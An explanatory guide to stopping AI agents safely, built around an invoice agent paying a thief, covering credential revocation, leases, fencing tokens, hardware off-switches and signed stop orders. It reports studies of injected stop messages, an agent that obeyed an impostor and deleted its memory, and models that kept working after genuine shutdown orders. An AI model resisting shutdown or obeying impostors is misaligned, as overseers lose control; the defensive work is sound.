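At 2:40 p.m. a clerk discovers that the invoice agent has been copying bank details from forged emails since noon, so about one payment in ten is going to a thief. The agent orders two payments a minute, averaging £5,000. The bank has received 240 in the queues sent at 1:00 and 2:00, and 24 of those went to the thief. Another 80 are in the queue to be sent at 3:00.

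The company's staff have agreed in advance that this agent is in a safe state when no copy is running, it has no working credentials, no queued payment can leave without a person's approval, and staff know the status of every payment. They have 20 minutes before the next queue goes to the bank.

1. **Refuse new tasks (2:40).** Staff close the agent's access to new invoices, which pile up in the mailbox for people to deal with. Each of the three copies now has only the invoice it was already working on.

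2. **Revoke credentials (2:41).** They revoke the agent's access to the payment service and end its browser session at the bank. Its email login goes too. Some services check only a credential's signature and expiry time and never ask whether the owner has revoked it. With such a service, a credential that had an hour left could let the agent add 120 more payments to the queue, while one with five minutes left would allow only ten. The company should find out beforehand which kind it has. It should also give staff their own credentials for the payment service, or this step will shut them out as well.

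3. **Cancel the queued payments (2:43).** Of the 80 payments in the queue, about 72 are legitimate, so staff put the whole queue on hold and cancel payments only after checking them. They can release urgent ones by hand. Revoking the credentials first keeps the agent from adding payments while they work. If the clerk had raised the alarm at 2:59, however, the queue would have come first. Staff should deal with whatever is about to become irreversible before they follow the rest of the list.

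4. **Stop the agent program (2:45).** Each copy gets one minute to record what it was doing and exit. Staff then end any copy that is still running and set the number of copies on the cloud platform to zero, so that the platform doesn't restart them.

5. **Save logs and weights (2:47).** The logs have stopped changing, but the servers must stay on for now, because many rented servers erase their temporary disks when they shut down. Staff copy the logs, the model's requests, the system prompt and the forged emails to storage that the agent could never alter. The NCSC also recommends protected logs, unchangeable where possible, so that investigators can trust them. The company can't copy the weights of a model it uses through a service, so it records the exact version and asks the AI developer to keep it. If it ran the model itself, it would save the weight files with their hashes.

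6. **Confirm that every copy has halted (from 2:55).** A copy that has gone quiet may only have lost its connection to the log. Staff therefore compare records from different companies: the cloud provider's list of running programs, the AI developer's count of requests from the account, and the payment service's record of refused attempts. If the cloud provider lists no copies but the developer is still receiving requests, there is a fourth copy somewhere, perhaps a test version on an engineer's laptop. An agent that retries every ten minutes can look stopped for nine, so staff have to watch for longer than the longest retry interval.

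7. **Reconcile the payments already made.** Staff compare the bank's records with the company's accounts. The bank lists 240 payments, but the accounts list only 239, because one copy crashed at 1:15 after ordering a payment and before recording it. Staff add the missing payment so that a restarted agent won't repeat it. They ask the bank to recall the 24 payments that went to the thief, worth £120,000, and pay the 24 suppliers who are still waiting.

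The danger had largely passed by 2:43, when staff put the queue on hold. The remaining steps take longer, and reconciliation may take days, but they aren't urgent. A unique reference number on each invoice would make the last step easier, because the payment service could reject a second payment with the same number.

### Cutting power first, and when that is right

Now suppose that at 2:40 the staff cut power to the agent program's servers. The agent halts within a second, but the 80 queued payments are on the payment service's computers and go to the bank at 3:00, including about £40,000 for the thief. The staff might still have held the queue, but cutting the power also shut down their payment screen, which ran on the same servers as the agent.

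A power cut can also destroy log entries, because programs often collect them in memory and write them to disk in batches to save time. If a copy of the agent writes its log every 30 seconds, a power cut can erase the record of a payment it has just ordered, and the next copy to start may make the payment again. That copy could start very soon, because a cloud platform that detects a failed server may launch the agent program on another one, where its unrevoked credentials still work.

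An abrupt stop is nevertheless the right choice if an orderly one would allow more harm than it avoids. Let h be the harm the system does each minute, t the extra minutes an orderly stop takes, and d the extra damage from stopping abruptly. The abrupt stop is better when:

h × t > d

For the invoice agent, no money leaves before 3:00, so h is zero until then and cutting the power prevents no loss. If the payment service sent each payment immediately, the thief would receive about £1,000 a minute, or £6,000 during a six-minute orderly stop. That is close to the cost of one accidental double payment. Staff could avoid most of either loss by revoking the payment credential first, which takes a minute and leaves the logs intact.

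Knight Capital, at the other extreme, was adding an average of 2.5 million dollars a second to its unwanted positions, so a careful six-minute shutdown would have added 900 million. No plausible damage to its logs could have outweighed that, so the firm should have cut the program's connection to the exchanges at once.

Disconnecting the network is often a better emergency measure than cutting the power. If an intruder is copying two terabytes of weights over a connection that takes 27 minutes, each minute of delay lets the intruder copy about another 4% of the file. Pulling the network cable stops the copying as fast as a power cut would, but preserves the machine's memory and logs for investigators. It also stops an agent on the server from sending new orders, though staff still have to deal separately with any that other systems have already accepted.

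Cutting power makes sense when the machine itself is dangerous, when the intruder controls the network equipment, or when the nearest person can reach only the plug. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. The child needs a switch on the oven that works without a password. Robots and vehicles need such a switch too.

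Engineers can reduce d in advance. The invoice agent could write each payment to a log on another company's servers before ordering it, so that a power cut would erase little. The payment service could automatically hold the queue whenever somebody revokes the credential behind it. With both measures, an abrupt stop would leave the company almost as well off as an orderly one, and staff would have less to get right under pressure.

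### Halting an agent that someone else runs

The company that owns the invoice agent can act in several places. The victim of somebody else's agent usually controls only its own systems and may not know whom to call. Hugging Face, for example, could act only on its own systems when it ended the July intrusion. Anyone running a website can likewise close an account, revoke a session, block an address or refuse a request, but the agent may then move on to another victim.

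Finding the agent's operator would allow a more complete stop. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to make their agents' activity as easy as possible for others to recognise. Organisations can use network addresses that anyone can look up to find the owner's name, or add identifying information to each message. This helps when a legitimate company's agent has gone wrong, but not with criminals, who won't identify themselves.

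Victims can also ask other companies for help, but they may not get it. The Conficker worm, which copied itself from computer to computer, began spreading in November 2008. Perez describes how antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that manage internet names worked together to contain it. One participant called the group a coalition of the willing that couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would leave.

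A more speculative approach is to make the agent stop itself by putting a message in what it reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test this on agents that browse the web. They gave the agents 550 harmful requests in eight areas, including harassment, cybercrime and collecting personal data. Each agent worked on copies of websites in a closed environment, and the second page it opened contained the stop message. They counted a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it reached the message, and they excluded agents that had already refused the task.

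They tried four kinds of message, then gave agents harmless tasks on pages with the same messages. On pages without any message, agents based on GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of the harmless tasks.

| Message on the page | Malicious agents halted, average over all models and set-ups | Harmless tasks still completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Text found by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A direct instruction to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
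| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Halt rates varied widely between models. In the best case, the text found by automated search halted 98% of the Grok-4.3 agents that could also see images. Averaged over all four messages, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 but only 9% for Gemma4. Gemma4 was also the least likely to refuse on its own. Without a message, it completed 99.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 38% for GPT-5.2.

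Agents were much harder to halt when their operators had told them to ignore such messages. On Grok-4.3, the best text halted 71% of all runs without that instruction and 31% with it. A model altered to remove its refusals never refused a task by itself, but the same text halted it in 39% of runs. The legal warning halted it in fewer than one run in 500. The criminals a website most needs to stop are also the most likely to alter a model or give it hostile instructions.

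The harm to legitimate agents is a bigger obstacle. If 1,000 agents based on GPT-5.2 visited a website in a day and ten of them were malicious, the text found by automated search would halt about five of the ten at the benchmark's rates. It would also reduce the number of legitimate agents that finish their tasks from 779 to 218, or about 112 lost tasks for each malicious agent halted. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the message only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk data exports. This would limit the losses, but legitimate agents that handle invoices also have to use the payment page.

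Performance outside the laboratory would probably be worse. In the benchmark, every agent that got far enough saw the message, but a real agent might never open that page or might discard the text. If only half of the agents saw it, the average for the best text would fall from 47% to below 24%. The researchers also ran each test only once, and they measured whether the agent stopped but not how much harm it had done.

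Better security could make this kind of stop even weaker. The message works like prompt injection, which developers train their models to ignore. A model that learns to ignore a stranger's instruction to send money may also ignore one to stop. Lee and colleagues instead propose a channel through which a website could prove its identity and give visiting agents rules they must follow. Operators of legitimate agents might adopt it, but criminals would have no reason to.

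A website's server can refuse an action whatever the agent's model does. A payment service, for example, can hold every first payment to a new bank account until a person confirms it by telephone. That rule would have held the thief's first payment at noon, even if nobody knew which model the agent used or who was running it.

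## Stopping when contact, equipment or operators are lost

Nearly every step that halted the invoice agent was a message to another company's computers, to revoke a credential, hold a queue or shut down a copy. Suppose a digger cuts the company's internet cable at 2:40 p.m., while the agent's rented servers stay connected to the model and the payment service. The staff send the right commands, but none arrive, and the agent goes on ordering £600,000 of payments an hour, about £60,000 of it for the thief. The staff can't tell whether a command was lost or only its confirmation, because in both cases they receive no reply.

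Agents that start other agents make this worse. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a programming assistant that has started 50 helpers, each with a credential that lasts an hour. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the helpers can keep changing the company's code until their credentials expire.

A fail-safe design lets the system run only while it keeps receiving permission, so a broken cable stops it just as an order would.

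### Four ways to act on silence

A watchdog timer counts down and cuts something off at zero unless a program or a person resets it first. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post, suggests putting one that a person must reset on the power supply of a cluster of AI processors. A commenter objected that this would not stop any copy of the model elsewhere. If an agent program resets its own watchdog, the timer will trigger when the program crashes, but not when the agent is still running and sending money to a thief.

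A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If an agent sends heartbeats, staff can tell that it has failed when they stop. For an agent to stop when it loses contact with the people or programs in charge of it, they must send heartbeats to the agent.

A lease is permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, devised the method for computers that kept copies of shared files. A computer could rely on its copy for, for example, ten seconds before it had to ask again. If it lost contact, the server waited for the lease to expire before changing the file, so lost messages caused delays but no errors.

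When an agent uses a short-lived credential, the service it connects to enforces the time limit. Deochake gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a permanent identity record with brief, narrow permissions, so that the company can let an agent's permission lapse and still keep the record of what it did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving helper agents a maximum lifespan, so that they shut down by themselves if they lose the agent that started them.

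### The lease, step by step

Suppose a renewal service in the company's building gives each copy of the invoice agent a 300-second lease. A proxy on the agent's side holds the payment credential and tracks the lease.

The renewal service works as follows:

1. It receives a request and checks which copy sent it.
2. It checks whether staff or an automatic monitor have ordered a stop.
3. If nobody has, it signs a lease that names the copy and the length of the permission.
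4. If somebody has, it refuses. It then waits out the longest possible delay before it treats the copy as halted or gives its work to another one.

The proxy has its own steps:

1. It notes the time and sends a request.
2. When a reply arrives, it checks the signature and sets the expiry to 300 seconds after the time it noted in step 1.
3. It asks again every 60 seconds. If a renewal fails, it keeps the old expiry and retries every few seconds.
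4. Before it passes on any action, it checks that the lease is still valid.
5. At expiry it accepts nothing new, allows up to 30 seconds for an action in progress to finish, and locks the credential.

The proxy counts the lease from when it sends its request, because counting from the reply would let a network delay lengthen the lease instead of shortening it. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recalls an incident at GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to cross the network. Gray and Cheriton account for such delays by subtracting the message delay and a margin for clock error from the time the holder may use the lease.

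### The longest delay before the halt

The worst moment to order a stop is just after the service has granted a lease. Call the length of the lease L. The proxy sent its request before the service replied, so with a perfect clock the lease ends no later than L after the order. If the proxy's clock runs slow, it ends up to e later. An action that started just before expiry may take a further time a. The longest delay D is therefore:

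D = L + e + a

If the lease is 300 seconds, the clock error is 3 seconds and the longest action takes 30 seconds, D is 333 seconds, or about five and a half minutes. In that time, the invoice agent could start about ten more payments, including one to the thief.

When the digger cuts the cable at 2:40, the proxy stops receiving renewals and the agent halts by 2:46 without the staff doing anything. But the 80 payments already in the queue would still leave at 3:00. To prevent that, the company has to make sure the payment service also needs a recent renewal before it sends a queue.

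A clock that runs 1% slow loses three seconds in 300. Gray and Cheriton show that only some clock errors are dangerous. A holder with a slow clock keeps working after its permission has ended, and an issuer with a fast clock may hand the work to somebody else too early. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals or an early halt. Kleppmann warns that a computer's ordinary clock can jump by minutes when somebody corrects it, so the proxy should use a timer that counts elapsed seconds and ignores the time of day.

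The duration of the longest action is harder to establish. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that in all of them, an action in progress could take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. The company should therefore measure how long a payment takes to complete at the payment service, rather than rely on a timeout setting in the agent program.

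Helpers can lengthen the delay. If an agent can give its helper a full 300-second lease in the last second of its own lease, the helper can continue for another five minutes, and a chain of three takes about 15 minutes to halt. A helper's lease should never outlast the lease of the agent that started it.

### What an outage costs

Halting agents when they lose contact also stops healthy ones. The proxy renews its permission every 60 seconds, and at the worst moment, just before a renewal, it has 240 seconds left. If the renewal service fails then and returns within 240 seconds, the next retry succeeds and the agents keep running. (A clock that runs 1% fast shortens this margin by about three seconds.) A longer outage starts to stop healthy agents. If 1,000 agents renew at evenly spread times, a 270-second outage halts about half of them, and one of just over 300 seconds halts them all.

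A longer lease makes the system more tolerant of outages but slower to stop. The table assumes five renewals per lease, a 1% clock error and a 30-second action.

| Lease | Renewal every | Longest delay before the halt | Outage that halts nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 91 seconds | Under 48 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 333 seconds | Under 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 61 minutes | Under 48 minutes |

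A proxy can tolerate longer outages by renewing its lease more often, which avoids the added shutdown delay of a longer lease. With a 300-second lease renewed every 10 seconds, it can keep running through a 290-second outage, and the longest delay before shutdown stays at 333 seconds. For 1,000 agents, that comes to 100 small requests a second, which one ordinary server can handle. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases added little load in their file system too. Ten-second leases kept the server's load within 5% of what it would have been with permanent leases.

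Deochake's design cuts the delay to 40 seconds, whereas with hour-long tokens, helpers could continue for up to 90 times as long. An agent in charge of helpers signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and each helper must attach a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service checks the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age, without contacting any other system. In tests with real agents, the checks made tool calls take 0.71% longer. Deochake also reports that measures such as grace periods and several delivery routes kept wrongful refusals to 0.01% even when the network was losing messages heavily. However, each second of grace delays the halt by a second.

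The design doesn't detect misbehaviour, so someone still has to notice it and stop the agent in charge. The helpers then lose access without receiving an order.

### When the operators are missing

A lease stops the invoice agent if it loses its connection to the renewal service. But if the service answers automatically, it will renew the lease for as long as it has power, and the agent will continue with valid permission even when everyone responsible for it is ill, locked out or unaware that they are on duty.

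The renewal service therefore needs a lease of its own, which only a person can renew. For example, the staff member on duty might confirm at the start of each eight-hour shift that somebody is watching. If nobody confirms, the service stops issuing leases, and the last agent halts up to 333 seconds later. Asking for confirmation every five minutes would be safer in theory, but people would soon press the button without looking. A long interval for people and a short one for machines is more realistic, provided the company accepts that an unattended agent may run for most of a shift.

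Some work can't be left unattended that long. The company could limit the agent to small payments once the last confirmation is more than an hour old, and allow large ones only when somebody is certainly there.

### Fencing tokens

A proxy can check its lease, find ten seconds left, and then freeze. Computers pause programs for many reasons, such as clearing memory or waiting for a slow disk. Kleppmann notes that some pauses have lasted several minutes. When the proxy resumes, it continues from the next instruction and sends the payment, even if the lease has expired. Another check just before sending wouldn't solve the problem, because the pause could come after that check too.

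The remedy is for the receiving service to check as well. With each new lease, the renewal service issues a number, called a fencing token, that is one higher than the last. The holder must attach this token to every command. In Kleppmann's example, the first holder gets 33 and freezes until its lease has expired. A second holder then gets 34 and sends a command. When the first holder resumes and sends its command with 33, the receiving service rejects it because it has already received 34. The developers of etcd, a database that many companies use to coordinate their servers, provide two small programs that reproduce the fault and demonstrate this remedy.

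Kleppmann's scheme needs one addition to handle a permanent stop. If staff halt the invoice agent for good, nobody takes over its work, so the payment service never receives token 34 and keeps accepting token 33. The renewal service could tell it to reject tokens below 34, but that message might also get lost. It is safer to put the expiry time in the signed lease and have the payment service check it against its own clock. The payment service then rejects any payment that arrives after the lease expires, however long the proxy was frozen.

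Fencing works only with services that check the numbers. A company can require this of its own databases and perhaps its payment provider, but not of every website an agent visits. The agent's requests to those websites can go through a gate on separate machines that makes the same checks. Khan built such a gate, which blocked every late action in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write. A request that has already left the gate can still arrive late, so some of the uncertainty remains.

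### Two companies locked out of their own systems

Leases don't remove the need to send orders, because a 333-second wait is too long for some emergencies. They also don't help staff whose own controls have failed, as happened at two large companies.

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program across its server clusters. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the program made thousands of machines send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the software that engineers use to manage the clusters, and these requests overwhelmed it. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They only had to remove the program, but they needed the control plane to do that. To regain access, they tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests and adding capacity, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36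 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the diagnosis.

OpenAI had tested the program on a smaller cluster without problems. The company acknowledged that it had no guaranteed way to get into an overloaded control plane and promised to build one. Anyone who had needed the control plane that afternoon to halt a dangerous agent would have had the same trouble getting in.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began when a routine maintenance command disconnected its data centres from one another. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) explains that a checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, followed the kind of rule this section recommends. A server that lost contact with the data centres withdrew from the internet, on the assumption that its own connection was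 faulty. This works well when one location has a problem, but on 4 October all the servers lost contact at once, so they all withdrew even though they were still working.

Many of the engineers' repair tools depended on the same name servers, and Facebook's separate emergency network was down too. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where the locks and security procedures that keep intruders out slowed them down. They then had to restore the load gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have caused new failures. A company that uses leases should prepare for a similar surge, since thousands of halted agents may all request permission when the renewal service returns.

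### What the stop needs for itself

Name lookup failed in both outages, so staff should keep the numerical addresses of the machines they need for a shutdown. They also need a connection that shares no equipment with the main one, such as a mobile or satellite link from another company. Labelling a connection "separate" on a network diagram doesn't ensure this, as Facebook found.

If staff sign in to every system through one company-wide page, a fault in that page also locks them out of the shutdown controls. A few emergency accounts, with hardware keys kept in a safe, avoid this. The control screen and its network equipment need a battery or a separate power supply, because staff may have to cut power to the servers they are trying to control.

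Every extra way into a system is also useful to an intruder. Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. The company can reduce this conflict between security and emergency access by giving the accounts used for an emergency stop very little power. If these accounts let operators refuse renewals and revoke credentials, but not read data or start an agent, someone who steals one can cause an outage but nothing worse.

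Leases make this emergency channel much simpler, because staff need to reach only one renewal service instead of hundreds of agents on several companies' servers. If every connection to the service fails, somebody can walk over and unplug it, which is a good reason to keep it in the company's own building, on machines that the agents can't use.

### Processors that run only with permission

A software lease works only where the operator installed it. Someone who steals a model's weights will leave out the proxy, and so will a company that buys smuggled chips to train a model in secret. Several researchers therefore propose putting the lease into the processor. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that such a switch has to turn the chip off when no signal arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown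 place.

Petrie's design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each one controls a minor but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and works in the same way:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has authority to license the chip.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number and returns it.
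3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's results become useless.

Because the random number changes each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a 2022 AI processor. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

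Other proposals change what happens when a licence expires or how licences are delivered. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would let an expired licence slow a chip instead of disabling it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "pause button" for governments, and people could handle renewals for chips that have no connection. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) issues licences online, which is slow, but checks them on the chip, which is fast, so a running model never has to wait for a distant authority.

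None of this is ready. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggested a simpler version in firmware, the software built into a chip, and thought existing chips might support it within a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, put hardware off-switches and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread. Chips already in use would keep running without any licence during those five and a half to eight years.

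An obvious objection is that owners have physical possession of their chips and could tamper with them. Ansari groups attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid the rules would mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can address. Well-funded criminal groups could attack the electronics of some chips, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the defences used in bank cards. A state could alter individual chips in a laboratory but could hardly alter thousands, so it would do better to corrupt the design or the factory. Ansari concludes that the aim should be to make tampering expensive and ensure it leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This fits Petrie's goal of preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, rather than of every chip.

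The objection about power is harder to answer with engineering. Whoever holds the signing key can switch off other people's data centres, and the states that control advanced chips, above all the United States, would probably hold it. Countries that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 would have good reason to refuse remote disablement. Ansari calls it politically speculative for this reason, and also warns of misuse by large AI companies and authoritarian governments. One proposal is to require approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

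The third danger is mass failure. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would eventually stop for good. A flaw in the security blocks could do the same to lawful users' chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in different places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days, to give people time to repair a broken connection or carry new licences in by hand. Even with these measures, if a data centre lost both its power and its network, its chips would restart with an allowance of zero.

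Licences that last for days also make the chip unsuitable for emergency shutdown, because a three-day licence allows up to three days of full use after the authority refuses to renew it. That is too slow to be useful against an agent that is paying a thief. A three-day limit would still be a great improvement for smuggled chips that might otherwise run for five years, and the research is worth funding for this purpose.

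### When silence should not mean stop

An invoice agent can halt whenever it loses contact, because most suppliers can wait a day. A hospital can't let all its software do the same. Suppose a program watches the heart readings of 200 patients and calls a nurse when one looks dangerous. If the hospital loses contact with the renewal service for ten minutes, the program halts and all 200 patients lose their monitoring at once, while staff are already dealing with a network failure.

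Whether to risk a needless stop depends on what silence usually means. Suppose that in 1,000 losses of contact, the software is dangerously faulty once and healthy 999 times. Let F be the harm from leaving the faulty program running and H the harm from halting a healthy one. Halting on silence is better only if:

F > 999 × H

The condition may well hold for the invoice agent, because halting it wrongly wastes a little staff time, while letting it run out of control could empty the account. The condition almost certainly doesn't hold for the heart monitor, where H could be a death.

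The hospital can avoid the choice by leasing only some of the software's permissions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly suggests that chips could always perform a basic set of safe actions, even without a licence. Without an outside connection, the heart monitor would still raise alarms on equipment in the ward but could no longer change patients' records. An agent that adjusts drug pumps could no longer alter a dose, and an alarm would call a nurse to take over.

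The pump itself still needs a safe state, but no single state suits every drug. Stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure can kill a patient within minutes. Continuing insulin at the last approved rate can be just as dangerous if the patient's blood sugar is falling. Clinicians have to decide for each drug what the pump does when it loses contact, and a nurse at the bedside needs a button that works without the network.

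## Protecting the shutdown from attackers and from the system being stopped

The nurse's button on the drug pump works without a network or a password, so it also works for a malicious visitor. An attacker may want to block a needed stop so that a system keeps doing harm, or trigger a false stop to halt a system that is working properly. A false stop can also make another crime easier. For example, a thief might halt the program that monitors an account for fraud before emptying the account.

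Measures against one attack often make the other easier. A password on the pump would keep the visitor out but slow the nurse down. Leases make a shutdown harder to block but easier to trigger. An attacker who cuts the company's cable can halt the invoice agent but can't keep it running. Anyone who overloads the renewal service for a little over five minutes halts every agent that depends on it. Perez points out a similar tension in the escalator button, which anyone present may press, with or without good reason.

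### Triton and the impostor

The attackers who put the Triton malware into the Saudi petrochemical plant were in a position to attempt both attacks. Someone who can reprogram the plant's safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, can make them ignore a dangerous pressure or shut down a plant that is running normally. In August 2017, a check inside some of the controllers found that the code on their duplicate processors no longer matched. The controllers went to their safe state and halted the process, and investigators then found the malware. The security firm FireEye thought the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident.

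According to *MIT Technology Review*, staff had blamed an earlier shutdown that June on a mechanical fault. An unexplained stop may be a sign of an attack, and a company that restarts the system without finding the cause may give the attacker a second chance. The controllers also have a physical key switch with a position that prevents anyone from changing their program over the network. Schneider Electric advised customers to leave it in that position except during maintenance. A company could similarly protect its renewal service by keeping the program on a disk that software can't write to.

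An impostor needed much less skill to take over an AI agent named Ash. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. One researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner, "Chris", on Discord, a chat service. In the channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused the researcher's requests. In a new private channel, without that history, Ash accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues list a system shutdown among the orders Ash obeyed, but in a screenshot caption they mention only that it began preparing one.

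In another trial, a researcher who was not Ash's owner used a real breach of privacy to make Ash agree to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered whenever somebody new wrote to it because it had no way to ignore messages or halt itself. Its owner then reversed the agreement with a single message.

### What a signature changes

A model that receives a stop request as plain text has to guess who wrote it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models guess wrong. They inserted a genuine stop request partway through recordings of agents working on software tasks, then recorded the model's next response. They also hid false requests in files and query results that the agents read, where the right response was to keep working. Finally, they repeated the genuine requests with a tool that let the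 model check the operator's signature.

| Model | False requests obeyed, no signatures | Genuine requests not obeyed, no signatures | Genuine requests not obeyed, signature check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 32 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 32 | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 32 | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 5 of 32 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 32 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
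| Fable 5 | 1 of 32 | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 32 | 47.5% | 11.7% |

Without signatures, the models that were best at obeying genuine requests were also the easiest to fool. The signature check improved obedience in six of the seven models. The figures for false requests are rough because 32 trials is a small sample. Qwen had no failures, but by the 3/n bound that is still compatible with a failure rate of 9%. The false requests also used only one wording, while the genuine ones used six.

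A valid signature shows who sent an order, but the model may still disobey it. In a separate set of tests on recorded sessions with real developers, models failed to stop in 1.4% of cases. In 61% of those failures, the software had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. In the tests without signatures, the model continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of failures. A monitor that looks for written refusals would miss these cases, so monitors have to watch what the agent does.

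It is safer for ordinary software, rather than the model, to check the signature and carry out the stop. The proxy that holds the invoice agent's payment credential can do both without input from the model. The proxy then rejects an impostor's message and carries out a genuine stop even if the model would resist it.

### How a signed stop works

A stop order for the invoice agent might contain the action, the copies it applies to, the time and a serial number. The staff member who sends it signs the whole order, by the same method that developers use to sign a model's files. When the proxy receives the order, it takes five steps:

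1. It checks that the signature belongs to somebody who may stop this agent.
2. It checks that the order names this agent, so that nobody can use a stop meant for a test copy against the real one.
3. It checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last order it accepted.
4. It locks the payment credential and shuts down the copies.
5. It returns a signed receipt with the serial number, so that staff know which order took effect.

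The serial number prevents a replay attack, in which somebody who can't forge an order records a genuine one and sends it again. Once the proxy has accepted order 58, it rejects any other copy. Otherwise, an attacker could use one recorded stop order to halt the agent every morning. A recorded restart order would be worse, because it could restart the agent minutes after staff had stopped it. The proxy must store the serial number where it will survive a power cut, or it will accept old orders again after it restarts.

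Orders can also arrive late. If stop 58 leaves the office at 2:41 and reaches the proxy at 2:50, the proxy should obey it unless a newer order has already arrived, because a late stop is usually better than none. But a restart order should expire after about a minute. Otherwise, an attacker could intercept it and deliver it the next day, after staff have found a new reason to keep the agent off.

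The company still needs the lease, because a signature can't help if the shutdown order never arrives. Some stops don't need a signature, such as a button in a locked room, where the lock already controls who can press it.

### Separate administrators and protected logs

Anyone who administers both an agent and its shutdown, or an intruder with that person's password, can disable the shutdown before misusing the agent. The company should therefore have one administrator for the agents and another for the renewal service and its list of authorised keys, and they should share no accounts. A small company with only two technicians can still divide these duties between them.

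Every stop and restart should go into a tamper-evident log, in which nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If entry 58 records a stop order from one clerk and an insider replaces the clerk's name with a colleague's, the hash of entry 58 will no longer match the hash stored in entry 59.

The insider could recalculate all the later hashes, or delete the end of the log, and leave a chain that looks intact. To prevent this, the company can send the latest hash to another company's server every minute. The insider could then rewrite only the past minute's entries undetected. The log won't prevent a false stop, but it will show whose key ordered it. That makes it less risky to let one person stop an agent alone.

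### One key to stop, two to restart

Suppose three members of staff hold keys for the invoice agent. Each is reachable 90% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls any particular key. If any one keyholder can order a stop, the company can't stop the agent only when all three are unreachable. An attacker can trigger a false stop with any of the three keys:

Stop available: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

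Open to abuse: 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%

If two keyholders must agree, the figures are:

Stop available: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

Open to abuse: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

The second approval reduces the risk of abuse to about a hundredth, but makes it 28 times as likely that staff can't order a stop when they need one. The choice depends on what each failure costs. Let M be the harm from a missed stop and N the harm from a false one. If the company expects to need one stop in the period that the 1% covers, the one-key rule is better when:

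(0.028 − 0.001) × M > (0.0297 − 0.0003) × N

M therefore has to be only about 9% greater than N. If the company expects to need a stop once in a hundred such periods, M has to be about 109 times N. The invoice agent's costs could meet even that condition, because a false stop might cost £2,000 in staff time and late payments, while four hours of uncontrolled payments to the thief at £60,000 an hour would cost £240,000, or 120 times as much.

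The company should require one key to stop the agent and two to restart it. Requiring two keys for a restart can delay payments to suppliers until a second keyholder answers, but if one key were enough, an attacker who held it could undo any stop. Two keyholders should also be able to cancel the third one's key, or a thief with that key could halt the agent again after every restart.

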